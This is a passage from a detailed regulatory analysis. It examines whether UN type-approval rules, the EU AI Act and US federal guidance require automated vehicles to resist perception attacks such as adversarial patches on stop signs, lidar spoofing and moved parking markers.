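A general refresh would be the obvious occasion to add camera, radar and lidar attacks, but the group has shown little sign yet of intending to. In 2023 it left AI out of its terms of reference because it had identified no AI-specific work to deliver, as its co-chair explained in GlobalAutoRegs' *CS/OTA updates informal group status report to GRVA* (2023). The draft terms from June 2026, which run to November 2029, don't mention AI or perception either, though they include support for the new rules on automated driving.

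### What the authority decides

For a car that relies on cameras and lidar, the manufacturer must show that it considered every threat in Part A of Annex 5 and any other relevant risk. If its risk assessment includes an attack on perception, it must also show a proportionate mitigation and "appropriate and sufficient" testing of that mitigation. The regulation doesn't limit how often a camera may miss signs altered with adversarial patches, or specify a laser attack that a lidar must withstand.

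The authority therefore decides whether patches are relevant to this car, whether a map check is a proportionate response and whether 300 printed patches are enough. In May 2022, China's expert told GRVA that the regulation's lack of pass/fail criteria made it difficult to base a national standard on it (GlobalAutoRegs reproduces the exchange). China has since written its own mandatory standard.

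Each authority has to fill the gap with its own methods and criteria. For example, the Italian Type Approval Authority (2022) published guidelines with separate procedures for auditing the company and assessing the vehicle. Before granting its first approval, an authority must upload its methods to a secure UN database, in enough detail for other authorities to see the minimum performance it requires. The other authorities then have 14 days to comment, and if a disagreement persists, GRVA has to agree on a common interpretation. This process could in principle produce a shared minimum for perception attacks, but only if an authority first sets one or objects that another authority has not.

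Under the regulation's current text, an authority could ask a taxi maker for results from tests against printed patches. But countries that apply the regulation recognise each other's approvals, so the company could apply to an authority that doesn't ask for those results.

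## What do the UN automated driving regulations demand of perception?

An authority that doesn't ask about patched signs under Regulation 155 can still ask when it approves the systems that steer and brake the car. Three UN regulations apply to these systems. Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping on motorways, Regulation 171 driver assistance, and Regulation 185, which WP.29 adopted on 24 June 2026, automated driving systems (ADS) in general. All three concern how the car behaves on the road, so a missed stop sign matters under them even if nobody has broken into a computer. It is less clear whether they require a manufacturer to allow for someone causing the miss on purpose.

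### Lane keeping and the 46-metre test

Regulation 157, from 2020, lets a car drive itself in its lane on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The speed limit was originally 60 km/h, but a 2022 amendment raised it to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes. Germany granted the first approval to Mercedes-Benz in December 2021.

This regulation is the most specific of the three about sensors. The car must perceive the full width of its own lane and of the lanes on either side, and the manufacturer must declare how far ahead the car can detect other road users. For a system limited to 60 km/h, that distance must be at least 46 metres, which the car covers in about 2.8 seconds at that speed. A technical service checks the declared distance on a track. The manufacturer must also explain how the system copes when bad weather reduces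 its detection range, and show that the sensors will still meet the minimum as they age.

Nobody interferes with the sensors during this test. A car that relied only on lidar could pass at 46 metres, but the removal attack by Sato and colleagues could hide an object from it until the car was 20 metres away.

Another clause comes closer to covering attacks. It provides that a single perception malfunction, without any failure, should not lead to a hazardous event. A phantom obstacle fits that description because the lidar is working and its output is still wrong. But a manufacturer meets the clause by describing its design strategy and satisfying the technical service that it is safe. A good explanation of how the camera checks the lidar might be enough, even if nobody had tested the car with a laser attack.

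Regulation 157 has a separate clause on cyberattacks, which requires that they not impair the system. The manufacturer demonstrates its security measures by complying with Regulation 155, so a Regulation 155 approval satisfies this clause but not the one on perception malfunctions.

### Driver assistance

Regulation 171 covers systems that steer and control speed for long stretches while a driver supervises. Drivers "always remain responsible for vehicle control", according to the official text on EUR-Lex, and must constantly monitor both their surroundings and the system.

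The manufacturer has to state the limits within which the system is designed to help, and the system should try to detect when it reaches one. The software can detect missing lane markings, but not a good adversarial patch that hides a stop sign, because its output is the same as for an ordinary junction without one. The regulation relies on the driver to notice the sign and brake. Regulation 155 also applies to the car, so the authority can raise cyberattacks under that regulation.

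Recent changes to these two regulations have been about other matters. In September 2026, GRVA adopted amendments to Regulation 157 on safety management and cross-border use, and to Regulation 171 on continued compliance, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

### What Regulation 185 asks a manufacturer to show

Regulation 185 covers automated driving at Level 3 and above in cars, buses, vans, lorries and two categories of light vehicle. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (the GTR) contains largely the same technical requirements for countries under the 1998 agreement.

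Neither text relies mainly on figures like the 46 metres. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

The draft GTR's performance requirements are broad. According to Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, they include detecting and responding to relevant objects and events in nominal, critical and failure situations. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, cites three more: the ADS must perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", its driving behaviour "shall not cause collisions", and it must comply with traffic rules.

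A driverless taxi that runs a stop sign because of an adversarial patch violates the clause requiring it to obey traffic rules, even if it hits no one. But it isn't in a failure situation, because all its parts are working. The responses the regulations prescribe for failures, such as switching to a redundant system or bringing the vehicle to a safe stop, help only if the automated driving system detects a problem.

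**The safety management system** is a set of company processes that must cover the whole life of the ADS, and the authority audits it. Its requirements extend to suppliers, so a carmaker could use it to require robustness from the company that makes its cameras. The Alliance wants NHTSA to treat compliance with established standards, including ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434, as satisfying the matching parts of the GTR. That would save duplicate work, but ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, and an authority that accepted it as sufficient for perception hazards would also be accepting that exclusion.

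**The safety case** has to show that the ADS is free of unreasonable risk. The draft calls for an independent review, but the Alliance says it doesn't specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company or what qualifications they need. The Alliance also argues that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the draft intends. The Alliance has an interest in making this argument because it opposes review before sale in the United States. The concern about capacity still applies to perception attacks, because an assessor has to know the research on these attacks to notice that a safety case leaves them out.

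Mutual recognition makes the first assessor's skill even more important. When Switzerland asked in January 2026 whether every authority had to meet the competence requirements in Regulation 185, the United Kingdom's representative replied that only the authority granting the approval did.

**Test environments** can be virtual, on a track or on real roads, and the manufacturer has to show that each is credible. An amendment from June 2026 requires the manufacturer to document the scope of every set of simulation tools and identify their limitations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). This would be useful for perception attacks because the manufacturer would have to explain what its simulations left out. For example, a simulated patch may lack the glare and colour errors of a printed one. When Cao and colleagues fed a phantom obstacle into a simulator as data, they tested the driving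 software but not the lidar's resistance to a laser.

**Confirmatory tests** let the authority check the manufacturer's claims for itself. In the draft GTR they are "at the option of the Contracting Party", and the Alliance complains that the draft doesn't precisely define the scenarios. An authority could therefore put a printed patch on a stop sign at a test track and see whether the taxi stops, but it would have to choose the patch and the pass mark.

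According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the United Kingdom listed inconsistencies in Regulation 185 in September 2026, including requirements with no specific provision for assessing them.

### After the car is on the road

The manufacturer must keep monitoring the ADS once it is in service. Consumer Reports describes three kinds of report in the draft: prompt notice of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on broader trends. The draft's reporting thresholds included an injury that needs medical attention and damage that requires a tow truck. The Alliance considers both too broad, because buying a bandage at a pharmacy could count as medical attention and a minor knock could disable a sensor, so that the vehicle needs a tow.

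The reporting thresholds look too narrow for perception attacks. When an adversarial patch makes the taxi run a stop sign, the event is reportable if the taxi hits a cyclist. It isn't reportable if the junction is empty, because nobody is hurt and nothing needs towing, even though the patch worked just as well. The manufacturer might therefore learn about the patch only from the first crash.

After a crash, investigators should have good evidence. The June amendments to the GTR made it mandatory to record images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. A car at a steady 50 km/h covers about 97 metres in seven seconds, so the recording would probably show the sign, and perhaps the patch too if the images are sharp enough.

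Better indicators could reveal some attacks earlier. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research on measures that could warn of danger before a crash, based on a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, following distance scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. Both measure how close the car comes to something else, so they might register a near miss caused by a patch, but not a car running a stop sign at an empty junction.

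A proposed change to the guidance on reporting cybersecurity incidents could matter for attacks on sensors. The earlier wording covered a compromised safety-relevant control unit. The new wording would cover "any cybersecurity threat identified" to such a unit, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. An adversarial patch compromises no control unit, so the earlier wording would not have covered it. The new wording might cover even a published patch design, if the authority accepts that the design threatens the computer running the classifier. The proposal also aligns reporting with Regulation 155 in countries that apply it, so the argument about what counts as a cyber threat would apply to reporting too.

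### Where deliberate acts appear

The draft GTR requires the safety case to address "reasonably foreseeable" situations. The Alliance objects that the draft doesn't specify how to measure foreseeability or how many scenarios are enough. A manufacturer could therefore reasonably include a published attack in its hazard analysis, or cite the vagueness to justify leaving it out.

The scenario annex describes what road users do. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, a group called Sentient Futures proposed in May 2026 that animals be added to the definition of other road users, and experts replied that the annex already listed animal behaviour as specifically as that of pedestrians and cyclists. A list organised by behaviour suits a cyclist who swerves or a deer that runs into the road, but not the patch, because whoever put it there may have left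 hours before the car arrives.

The guidance and interpretation document is meant to explain both regulations and the evidence they call for. GlobalAutoRegs' summaries of the drafts and the many proposed changes, up to mid-November 2026, cover subjects such as handing control back to a driver, choosing a safe place to stop and company safety policy. Apart from the proposal on reporting cyber threats, they don't mention hostile acts. The summaries are short, so the documents could contain an example that they leave out, but a separate category of hostile scenarios would probably have been mentioned.

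Even an explicit example would have limited force, because the guidance explains the rules "without introducing new obligations", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). WP.29 is also not due to consider adopting the guidance until March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), about two months after Regulation 185 is expected to take effect.

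### The statement on AI and the cybersecurity review

On 19 December 2025 OICA, which represents vehicle manufacturers, and CLEPA, which represents European suppliers, submitted a paper asking for clarification of the draft GTR's statement on the use of artificial intelligence, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025). The treatment of AI matters here because adversarial examples exploit a weakness of machine-learning models in particular. A requirement aimed only at neural networks would be hard to reconcile with the GTR's aim of being technology neutral. A requirement that the car still stop at an altered stop sign would avoid this problem because it would apply to any kind of software.

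In October 2026, after the vote, the Netherlands presented an "AI management system" to the UN group working on AI in vehicles. It would regulate AI through company processes, including data management and model testing, rather than through AI test procedures for particular products. It would also avoid requiring a new approval for each model update. This could help a manufacturer more quickly release a classifier retrained to resist a new adversarial patch, but it wouldn't give an authority a way to check that the retraining had worked.

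Another UN document on AI is stricter about retraining. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it treats a retrained model as a new version of the system that needs validation, verification and assessment again. This precaution is sensible, but cars remain exposed to the patch during those checks.

Japan has raised the harder case of end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model performs the whole driving task from perception to decision. In its October 2026 paper, Japan noted that these systems depend less on detailed maps and that their decisions are difficult to inspect. Both points make a patched stop sign harder to defend against, because the best defence in the earlier safety case was a map showing the sign and an alert when the map and the camera disagreed. An end-to-end car may have no such map, and it may not produce a separate list of detected signs to compare with one.

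The UN's cybersecurity group was scheduled to review the cyber and software requirements in the ADS regulation on 21 and 22 April 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The review doesn't seem to have changed much, since the summary of the final amendments to Regulation 185 mentions numbering, fallback and data recording, but not cybersecurity.

An ADS must incorporate cybersecurity capabilities, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's overview of the drafts. AUTOCRYPT describes the GTR's treatment of cybersecurity as consistent with Regulation 155. An authority that has approved a vehicle under Regulation 155 would therefore probably not ask for a second cybersecurity assessment.

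That approval is not a complete answer, even for ordinary hacking. Regulation 155 leaves unresolved the operator risks that the United Kingdom has raised, and Regulation 185 permits someone to shut down the ADS remotely. Countries that use the GTR also need not apply Regulation 155, and where they don't, there is no approval to rely on.

### A general safety duty or a matter for cybersecurity approval?

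Regulation 185's general duty can be read as already covering foreseeable attacks. An ADS must be free of unreasonable risk, and the requirements to obey traffic rules and avoid causing collisions do not distinguish between accidental and deliberate causes. Researchers have published attacks on signs and lidars for years, so a manufacturer can hardly call such attacks unforeseeable.

The comparison with a human driver strengthens this argument. Perception attacks usually exploit a difference between how machines and people see, so they often don't affect a human driver.

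| What someone has done | What a competent driver would do | What the comparison asks of the car |
|---|---|---|
| Put a patch on a stop sign | See the sign and stop | Stop |
| Fired laser pulses at the lidar | See a clear road and carry on | Avoid braking hard for the phantom |
| Forged satellite-navigation signals | Steer by sight | Stay in its lane |
| Removed the stop sign | Possibly drive into the junction | Perhaps only ordinary caution |

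A manufacturer doesn't have to apply the comparison one situation at a time, though. Proposed guidance describes the competent and careful driver as a "general concept" and doesn't presume that any one approach is better, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. If a company compares crash rates across its whole fleet, a rare attack hardly affects the average. The company could also argue that the attacker, not the car's driving behaviour, caused the collision. The Alliance notes that the draft acknowledges that causation can be complex. The traffic-rule clause is harder to avoid, because it is clear whether the car stopped at the sign.

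The other reading is that the regulation doesn't mention attacks because it leaves them to cybersecurity approval. WP.29 already has a regulation and an expert group for cybersecurity, and the proposed reporting guidance refers to Regulation 155. ISO makes a similar division between ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434. A manufacturer could fairly argue that WP.29 would have mentioned laser attacks somewhere in two long regulations if it had wanted them in the safety case.

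This reading works well for someone who hacks into the car, but it could leave a gap for the patch. A manufacturer could tell the cybersecurity assessor that a patched sign involves no cyber threat, and then tell the safety assessor that deliberate attacks belong to cybersecurity. Each answer is defensible, but together they would mean that nobody checks whether the car stops. A country that adopts the GTR without Regulation 155 might not even have a cybersecurity assessor to ask.

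The general duty is therefore the better reading. It concerns what the car does, and a broad duty normally applies to every cause that the text doesn't exclude. But while the duty gives an authority grounds to ask about perception attacks, it doesn't oblige the authority to run a test. One authority might accept a manufacturer's plausible argument about maps and multiple sensors, while another might insist on seeing the car stop at a stop sign with an adversarial patch on it.

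### Entry into force and next steps

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July 2026. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will be considered adopted and enter into force after six months, so the likely date is 30 January 2027. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) also gives January 2027. The six-month period in the treaty notice means Regulation 185 cannot take effect in roughly a month, the timing that UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported for the rules.

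No authority can grant an approval under it before then. In May 2026, Inside Global Tech expected the EU to incorporate the regulation into its type-approval rules shortly after the WP.29 vote, with Japan and South Korea likely to follow.

The GTR, which WP.29 established in June, still has to pass into national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that countries under the 1998 agreement are expected to start that process and to notify WP.29 if they conclude they can't adopt the regulation. China has gone further than most; its industry ministry said in June that it had drafted a mandatory national standard covering the GTR's core technical content and was seeking final approval, according to Beijing Daily's *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026).

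A new drafting group will start work on the next version at a meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, and has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the agenda includes end-to-end systems and assessments of SOTIF and the competent and careful driver. Any of these topics would be a natural place to settle whether a safety case must deal with deliberately misleading inputs.

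## What does the EU AI Act add for vehicles?

Article 15 of the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) explicitly mentions deliberately misleading inputs. It requires "high-risk" AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to withstand outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change what the systems do. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data and against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the article calls adversarial examples or model evasion.

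The patched stop sign fits this description, whether or not anyone has broken into the car. The laser phantom also fits if the attacker has searched for an arrangement of points that the neural network classifies as an object, as Cao and colleagues did. A laser that only blinds the sensor fits less well, because it defeats the hardware rather than the model. If Article 15 applied to cars, it would oblige carmakers to address such attacks, but it sets no pass mark, so somebody would still have to decide how many patched signs a classifier may miss.

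### How the Act exempts cars from Article 15

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that is covered by a law in Annex I and needs an outside assessment before sale. Type approval is such an assessment. The sign classifier in a driverless taxi is a safety component because its failure would endanger people. Software that reads signs only to display the speed limit might not be one. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the Digital Omnibus on AI, a July 2026 regulation that amended the Act, excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance.

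Section A of Annex I lists laws on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices, whose high-risk AI will have to meet Article 15 directly. Section B lists laws on aircraft, ships, trains and motor vehicles, including Regulation 2018/858, the EU's type-approval framework, and Regulation 2019/2144, which sets vehicle safety requirements.

Article 2(2) exempts Section B products from almost the whole Act. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, shows that the only provisions that still apply are Article 6(1), a new Article 60a on road testing, and Articles 102 to 112, most of which amend other laws. The taxi's classifier is therefore high-risk, but its manufacturer has none of the duties that normally come with that label.

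Two of the amending articles concern cars. Article 107 adds a paragraph to Regulation 2018/858 about delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the Commission adopts under powers given to it by the European Parliament and the Council. When such an act concerns AI safety components, the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act (Articles 8 to 15) "shall be taken into account", according to the European Commission's *Article 107*. Article 109 adds a nearly identical sentence to Regulation 2019/2144 about implementing acts, in which the Commission sets uniform technical specifications.

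The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that this instruction covers only the requirements for the AI system itself, not the Act's separate obligations on the companies that provide and use high-risk AI.

The instruction also does not apply to many functions of ordinary cars. In the consolidated text of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), it appears only in Article 11, on vehicles that can drive without continuous supervision. Article 6 requires intelligent speed assistance, which can read the speed limit from road signs, and Article 7 requires automatic emergency braking. The Commission can therefore revise the rules for both systems under those articles without considering adversarial examples.

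There may be another gap, because neither of the new paragraphs mentions delegated acts under Article 4 of Regulation 2019/2144. The Commission can use these acts to make a UN regulation compulsory by adding it to the EU regulation's list. In 2022 it intended to cover Level 3 cars this way, by listing UN Regulation 157. If it also lists UN Regulation 185, it could bring the UN's new automated driving rules into EU law without any express duty to consider Article 15.

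### What the Commission must do

Recital 49 of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains the purpose of the instruction. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties of their own. Under Recital 49, the Commission should take the requirements into account based on each sector's "technical and regulatory specificities", without interfering with existing approval and enforcement arrangements. Vehicle authorities therefore keep their role, and the Commission can adapt Article 15 to cars instead of copying it.

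It is less clear whether the Commission could consider Article 15 and then leave it out. A recital in the Digital Omnibus suggests that it could not, because it states the expectation that the Section B laws "will, in due course, incorporate requirements corresponding to" Articles 8 to 15.

The Omnibus's treatment of machinery suggests the opposite. It moved machinery from Section A to Section B but gave the Commission much firmer instructions than it has for cars. The Commission "shall adopt" delegated acts that reflect the AI Act's requirements and some of the company obligations that the instruction for cars leaves out, including quality management and the reporting of serious incidents. Those acts must apply by 2 August 2028. The legislators did not include the same instructions for cars in the Omnibus, although they could have.

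The weaker reading is therefore more convincing. When the Commission adopts an implementing act on automated vehicles that concerns AI safety components, it has to consider Article 15 and should be able to explain how it did so. The instruction doesn't require the Commission to reproduce the article, adopt a new act or reopen an old one.

### The position in December 2026

The Commission doesn't appear to have incorporated Article 15 into any vehicle act yet. It last amended its main rules on automated driving in March 2026, before the instruction applied, and that amendment doesn't mention the AI Act. In July, the Omnibus still described incorporation as a future step.

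The Omnibus changed this route only slightly. Articles 102 to 110 have applied since 27 July 2026, six days earlier than planned. The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk requirements for Annex I products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The instruction already applies and the wording of Article 15 is settled, although the Commission could treat the later date as a reason to wait.

The Omnibus also added the "taken into account" instruction to seven more articles of the aviation regulation, because the original Act had added it to only some of the relevant powers there. It made no similar correction for speed assistance or emergency braking in cars.

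Article 60a is the one new provision that directly connects Article 15 to cars. It lets member states allow real-world tests that check whether AI in Section B products meets Articles 8 to 15. The tests are optional for both countries and manufacturers. A country that wants them must adopt a framework for them and notify the Commission, and each manufacturer must agree a test plan with the relevant authority. The authorities must also remove practical obstacles to using public infrastructure. This could help a manufacturer that wants to put a printed patch on a real stop sign, since it would otherwise need permission from whoever owns the sign.

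The Omnibus gives no date for carrying the requirements into vehicle law beyond "in due course", and the Commission has been late with a similar plan before. In 2022 it said that by July 2024 it would adopt requirements for approving fully automated vehicles in unlimited numbers. The first ones arrived in March 2026 and covered only automated valet parking.

By 7 July 2027, the Commission must report on how well the systems required by Regulation 2019/2144 work, including the error rate of speed assistance in real driving, and it may propose changes to the law. It must also ask the European standards bodies, "without undue delay", for standards that help companies meet the AI Act and the Annex I laws together. That request could lead to a standard for testing sign classifiers against patches, though it doesn't mention one.

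### The EU's own automated driving rules

Until vehicle law incorporates Article 15, the closest EU rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*. They cover fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route, and vehicles that park themselves.

The cybersecurity clause requires protection "from unauthorised access in accordance with UN Regulation No 155". An attacker can put a patch on a stop sign without such access, so the clause is narrower than Article 15 and arguably narrower than Regulation 155 itself.

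The hazard analysis is more useful. The manufacturer has to show how the vehicle would avoid or reduce hazards under a list of headings, and several of them come close to a perception attack:

- **Intentional tampering** covers tampering with the automated driving system (ADS). The sign isn't part of that system, so a patch on it probably doesn't count.
- **Cybersecurity threats** refers back to the analysis under Regulation 155, along with the uncertainty about what counts as a cyber threat.
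- **Operational disturbances** include "lack of or wrong comprehension of the vehicle environment". A patched sign that the classifier misses fits this well, and the heading doesn't exclude deliberate causes.
- **Problems with off-board infrastructure** covers equipment outside the vehicle that supports the system.

The regulation's definition of operational safety also helps because it covers hazards from missed detections and from disturbances from sources such as infrastructure, when no part of the system has a fault. Unlike ISO 21448, which covers similar hazards, the definition does not exclude cybersecurity threats.

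The manufacturer must also meet two kinds of safety target. One is for overall risk, for which the regulation gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. A fleet of 1,000 taxis, each driving 4,000 hours a year, would take two and a half years to reach ten million hours, so the effect of a rare attack could easily go unnoticed in the average.

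The other target is that the vehicle must not increase the risk compared with manual driving in any safety-relevant scenario. This is much harder to meet if the patched stop sign counts as a scenario, because a human driver would normally see the sign and stop. A manufacturer couldn't offset a failure there with good results elsewhere. The regulation doesn't list the patched sign as a scenario, so the authority would have to insist on including it.

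An authority would have the power to insist on a test with a patch. It may test any of the performance requirements, which include detecting traffic signs and obeying traffic rules. It must also check some scenarios that are critical for detection, and the regulation gives an object that is difficult to detect as an example. As with the UN rules, the authority would have to come up with the idea of using a patch on its own.

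The regulation improves on ISO/SAE 21434 in one respect, by requiring effective communication between the departments responsible for functional safety, operational safety and cybersecurity. Operational safety is close to the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which ISO/SAE 21434 leaves off its list of related disciplines.

### Altered markers in a car park

In automated valet parking, the driver gets out at a drop-off point and the car finds a space by itself. Some systems use localisation markers, which are printed patterns at known positions on walls or pillars, to help work out where the car is. When the camera detects a marker, the software looks up the marker's position and uses it to calculate the car's.

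The rules have allowed such markers since 2022, but the approval scheme limited each type of fully automated vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added requirements for valet parking so that manufacturers could sell these cars without that limit. It took effect on 24 March 2026, according to the transport industry body ERTICO.

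Suppose someone peels a marker off a pillar and sticks it up again three metres further along. The camera reads the marker correctly, but the software looks up its old position, so the car's estimate of its own position is off by three metres. A cryptographic signature in the pattern wouldn't help, because it could prove who made the marker but not where the marker is now.

One clause in the 2026 regulation could cover this. If the parking function relies on information from outside the vehicle, the "availability, compatibility and security of such information shall be ensured". The car relies on a marker's position, so the natural reading is that someone has to protect that information, though the regulation doesn't specify how. The manufacturer is solely responsible for compliance, even when another company runs the car park.

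The listed tests deal mostly with information that is missing, and an altered marker provides information that is false.

| What happens | Closest listed test | Would the test cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Something covers the car's camera | Sensor occlusion | Yes |
| The radio link to the car park drops out | Interrupted wireless signal | Yes |
| A marker falls off | Critical fault in the infrastructure | If the authority chooses that fault |
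| Someone moves a marker | Critical fault in the infrastructure | Only if the authority counts false information as a fault |

The authority sets the pass and fail criteria and may add scenarios, so it could move a marker itself and watch what the car does, but it isn't required to.

Other safeguards don't depend on the markers. The car may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path. If its own sensors work, a car that has misjudged its position should still stop for a pedestrian. It could also check the position it calculates from a marker against its wheel sensors. At 10 km/h a car covers about 2.8 metres in a second, so a sudden three-metre jump should look suspicious. The regulation doesn't require this check, which wouldn't work at the start of a trip if the car had no earlier position to compare.

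The manufacturer's operating manual must include checks and maintenance of outside infrastructure where safety depends on them. Regular inspections could find a moved marker, but perhaps not before the next car reaches it. The EU rules provide some protection against altered markers through a general security duty, but no listed test specifically checks that protection.

### Should type approval do this work?

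One argument for leaving cars to type approval is that vehicle authorities and technical services know how braking systems work and have test tracks. They can judge whether a map or a second sensor makes up for a weak classifier, whereas an assessor who looked only at the AI model might demand a more robust classifier when a map would protect people better. Taylor Wessing also expects the narrower definition of a safety component to bring AI Act assessments closer to established methods such as ISO 21448 and Regulation 155.

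The other main argument is that manufacturers shouldn't have to prove the same thing twice. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* describes removing overlapping requirements as one of the main goals of the 2026 changes. Duplication is a reasonable concern for a carmaker that already needs approvals for cybersecurity, software updates and automated driving.

The Act's treatment of Section A products weakens both arguments. Manufacturers of these products follow the assessment procedure in their own sector's law, which then also covers the high-risk requirements. The Act could have treated cars the same way, with the type-approval authority checking compliance with Article 15 along with the existing requirements. This would have added paperwork but not necessarily a second test.

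Bodies that apply to assess high-risk AI under the Act must specify which kinds they want to assess, and systems that process images and video have their own classification code. The Act doesn't require this of the technical services that test cars, which may know very little about adversarial patches even if they know a great deal about brakes.

The strongest objection to the present arrangement is that the robustness duty may never apply to cars. The Omnibus lists vulnerability to third-party attacks among the AI-specific risks that the AI Act is meant to address, and describes the AI Act as complementing product laws. For cars, it will do so only if the Commission decides to adopt a new act and to include something like Article 15 in it.

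The EU kept machinery under its own law and set a deadline for adding the AI requirements. This approach combines expert regulators with a binding duty, and it would also suit cars. Without waiting for a deadline, the Commission could add altered signs and markers to the hazard analysis in Regulation 2022/1426 and require authorities to test at least one of each.

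## What does United States federal law require?

No Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) requires a car to withstand a cyberattack, or to keep recognising signs and obstacles while someone tries to deceive it. A manufacturer can therefore certify a driverless taxi for sale in the United States without ever testing it on a stop sign with a patch added to deceive it. NHTSA mentions altered road signs in its cybersecurity guidance, but the guidance is voluntary. Two bills in Congress would require safety cases for automated vehicles, but neither has passed.

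### What a federal standard can contain

For example, FMVSS 135, the brake standard for light vehicles, sets the distance within which a car must stop once the brakes come on, but not when they must come on. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the standard's requirement for hand or foot controls in vehicles that no human will ever drive, while keeping the stopping distances. According to the law firm Covington (2026), NHTSA treats whether the brakes come on when they should as "an independent question" about the automated driving system (ADS). A taxi could therefore drive past a patched stop sign without slowing and still have brakes that comply with the standard.

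A new standard could fill this gap, but the statute requires any standard to be practicable, meet the need for motor vehicle safety and use objective terms. The test procedures must also be objective and let manufacturers make sure that their vehicles comply, as NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains.

Objectivity is the hardest condition for a rule on perception attacks to meet. No authority judges an American manufacturer's evidence before sale, so the manufacturer has to work out from the text of the standard whether its vehicle complies. Suppose NHTSA required cars to stop at any stop sign altered to deceive them. Two laboratories would choose different patches and could get opposite results for the same car, so no manufacturer could be sure of complying. NHTSA could instead publish five patch designs and specify their size, their position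 on the sign and the car's approach speed. Any laboratory could repeat that test, but manufacturers could train their classifiers on those five patches, and an attacker would use a different one.

To show a safety need, NHTSA would have to explain why the danger justifies a rule, and most of the evidence comes from researchers' experiments rather than crashes. Whether a rule is practicable depends on the vehicle. A taxi that stays within a mapped city can use its map to stop at signs its camera misses, but a car sold to drive anywhere may not have a reliable map.

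A January 2025 executive order also poses a political obstacle, because it requires agencies to take ten deregulatory actions for every new regulatory one. This may matter less than it seems, since Covington counted 14 deregulatory rules that NHTSA published on a single day in June 2026.

### The 2022 guidance on sensor manipulation

NHTSA's *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022) advises manufacturers, in recommendation G.6, to consider the risks of sensor vulnerabilities and of attempts to manipulate sensor signals. Its examples are GPS spoofing, road sign modification, lidar and radar jamming and spoofing, camera blinding, and the "excitation of machine learning false positives".

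G.6 is much more direct than UN Regulation 155, which doesn't mention cameras, radar or lidar. NHTSA also calls the manipulation of sensor data "an emerging area of cybersecurity", so a patch on a stop sign counts as a cybersecurity problem even if nobody has broken into the car.

NHTSA cites published work for each example, including McAfee's 2020 research on driver assistance (for modified road signs) and a 2019 study of Tesla's Autopilot by Tencent's Keen Security Lab (for false positives). The false positive example covers the phantom obstacle, and the road sign example covers the patch that hides a stop sign. None of the examples covers a printed shirt that hides a pedestrian from the camera, but NHTSA introduces them with "such as", so the list isn't meant to be complete.

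The draft of G.6 used "or" instead of "and" before the last item in its list of attacks. The National Motor Freight Traffic Association objected that a manufacturer could then pick one attack and ignore the others. NHTSA agreed and changed the word, as it explained in the Federal Register notice announcing the guidance.

G.6 still uses the weak word "consider", so a company could follow it by discussing patches at one meeting, judging them unlikely and doing nothing more. Other recommendations go further, calling for manufacturers to remove unreasonable risks to safety-critical systems or reduce them to acceptable levels, and to commission penetration tests, in which testers attack the product as a hostile outsider would. The testers should not have worked on the product's development and should have strong incentives to find weaknesses.

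Together, these recommendations would support hiring a team to attack the sign classifier with printed patches. But NHTSA doesn't say this explicitly, and a manufacturer could reasonably limit its penetration tests to software and radio links.

NHTSA's guidance is voluntary, though the agency expected many companies to follow it. Some commenters wanted the guidance to refer to UN Regulation 155. NHTSA declined because that regulation sets standards for type approval, which the United States doesn't use.

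NHTSA also declined to write separate guidance for vehicles with an ADS. It argued that the technical sources of vulnerability, and the tools for addressing them, were unlikely to differ much from those of other vehicles, even if the public might tolerate far less risk. This argument is fair for conventional hacking but less convincing for perception attacks, because a driverless taxi has no supervising driver to notice a stop sign altered with an adversarial patch.

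### The AV Framework and the rulemaking on performance

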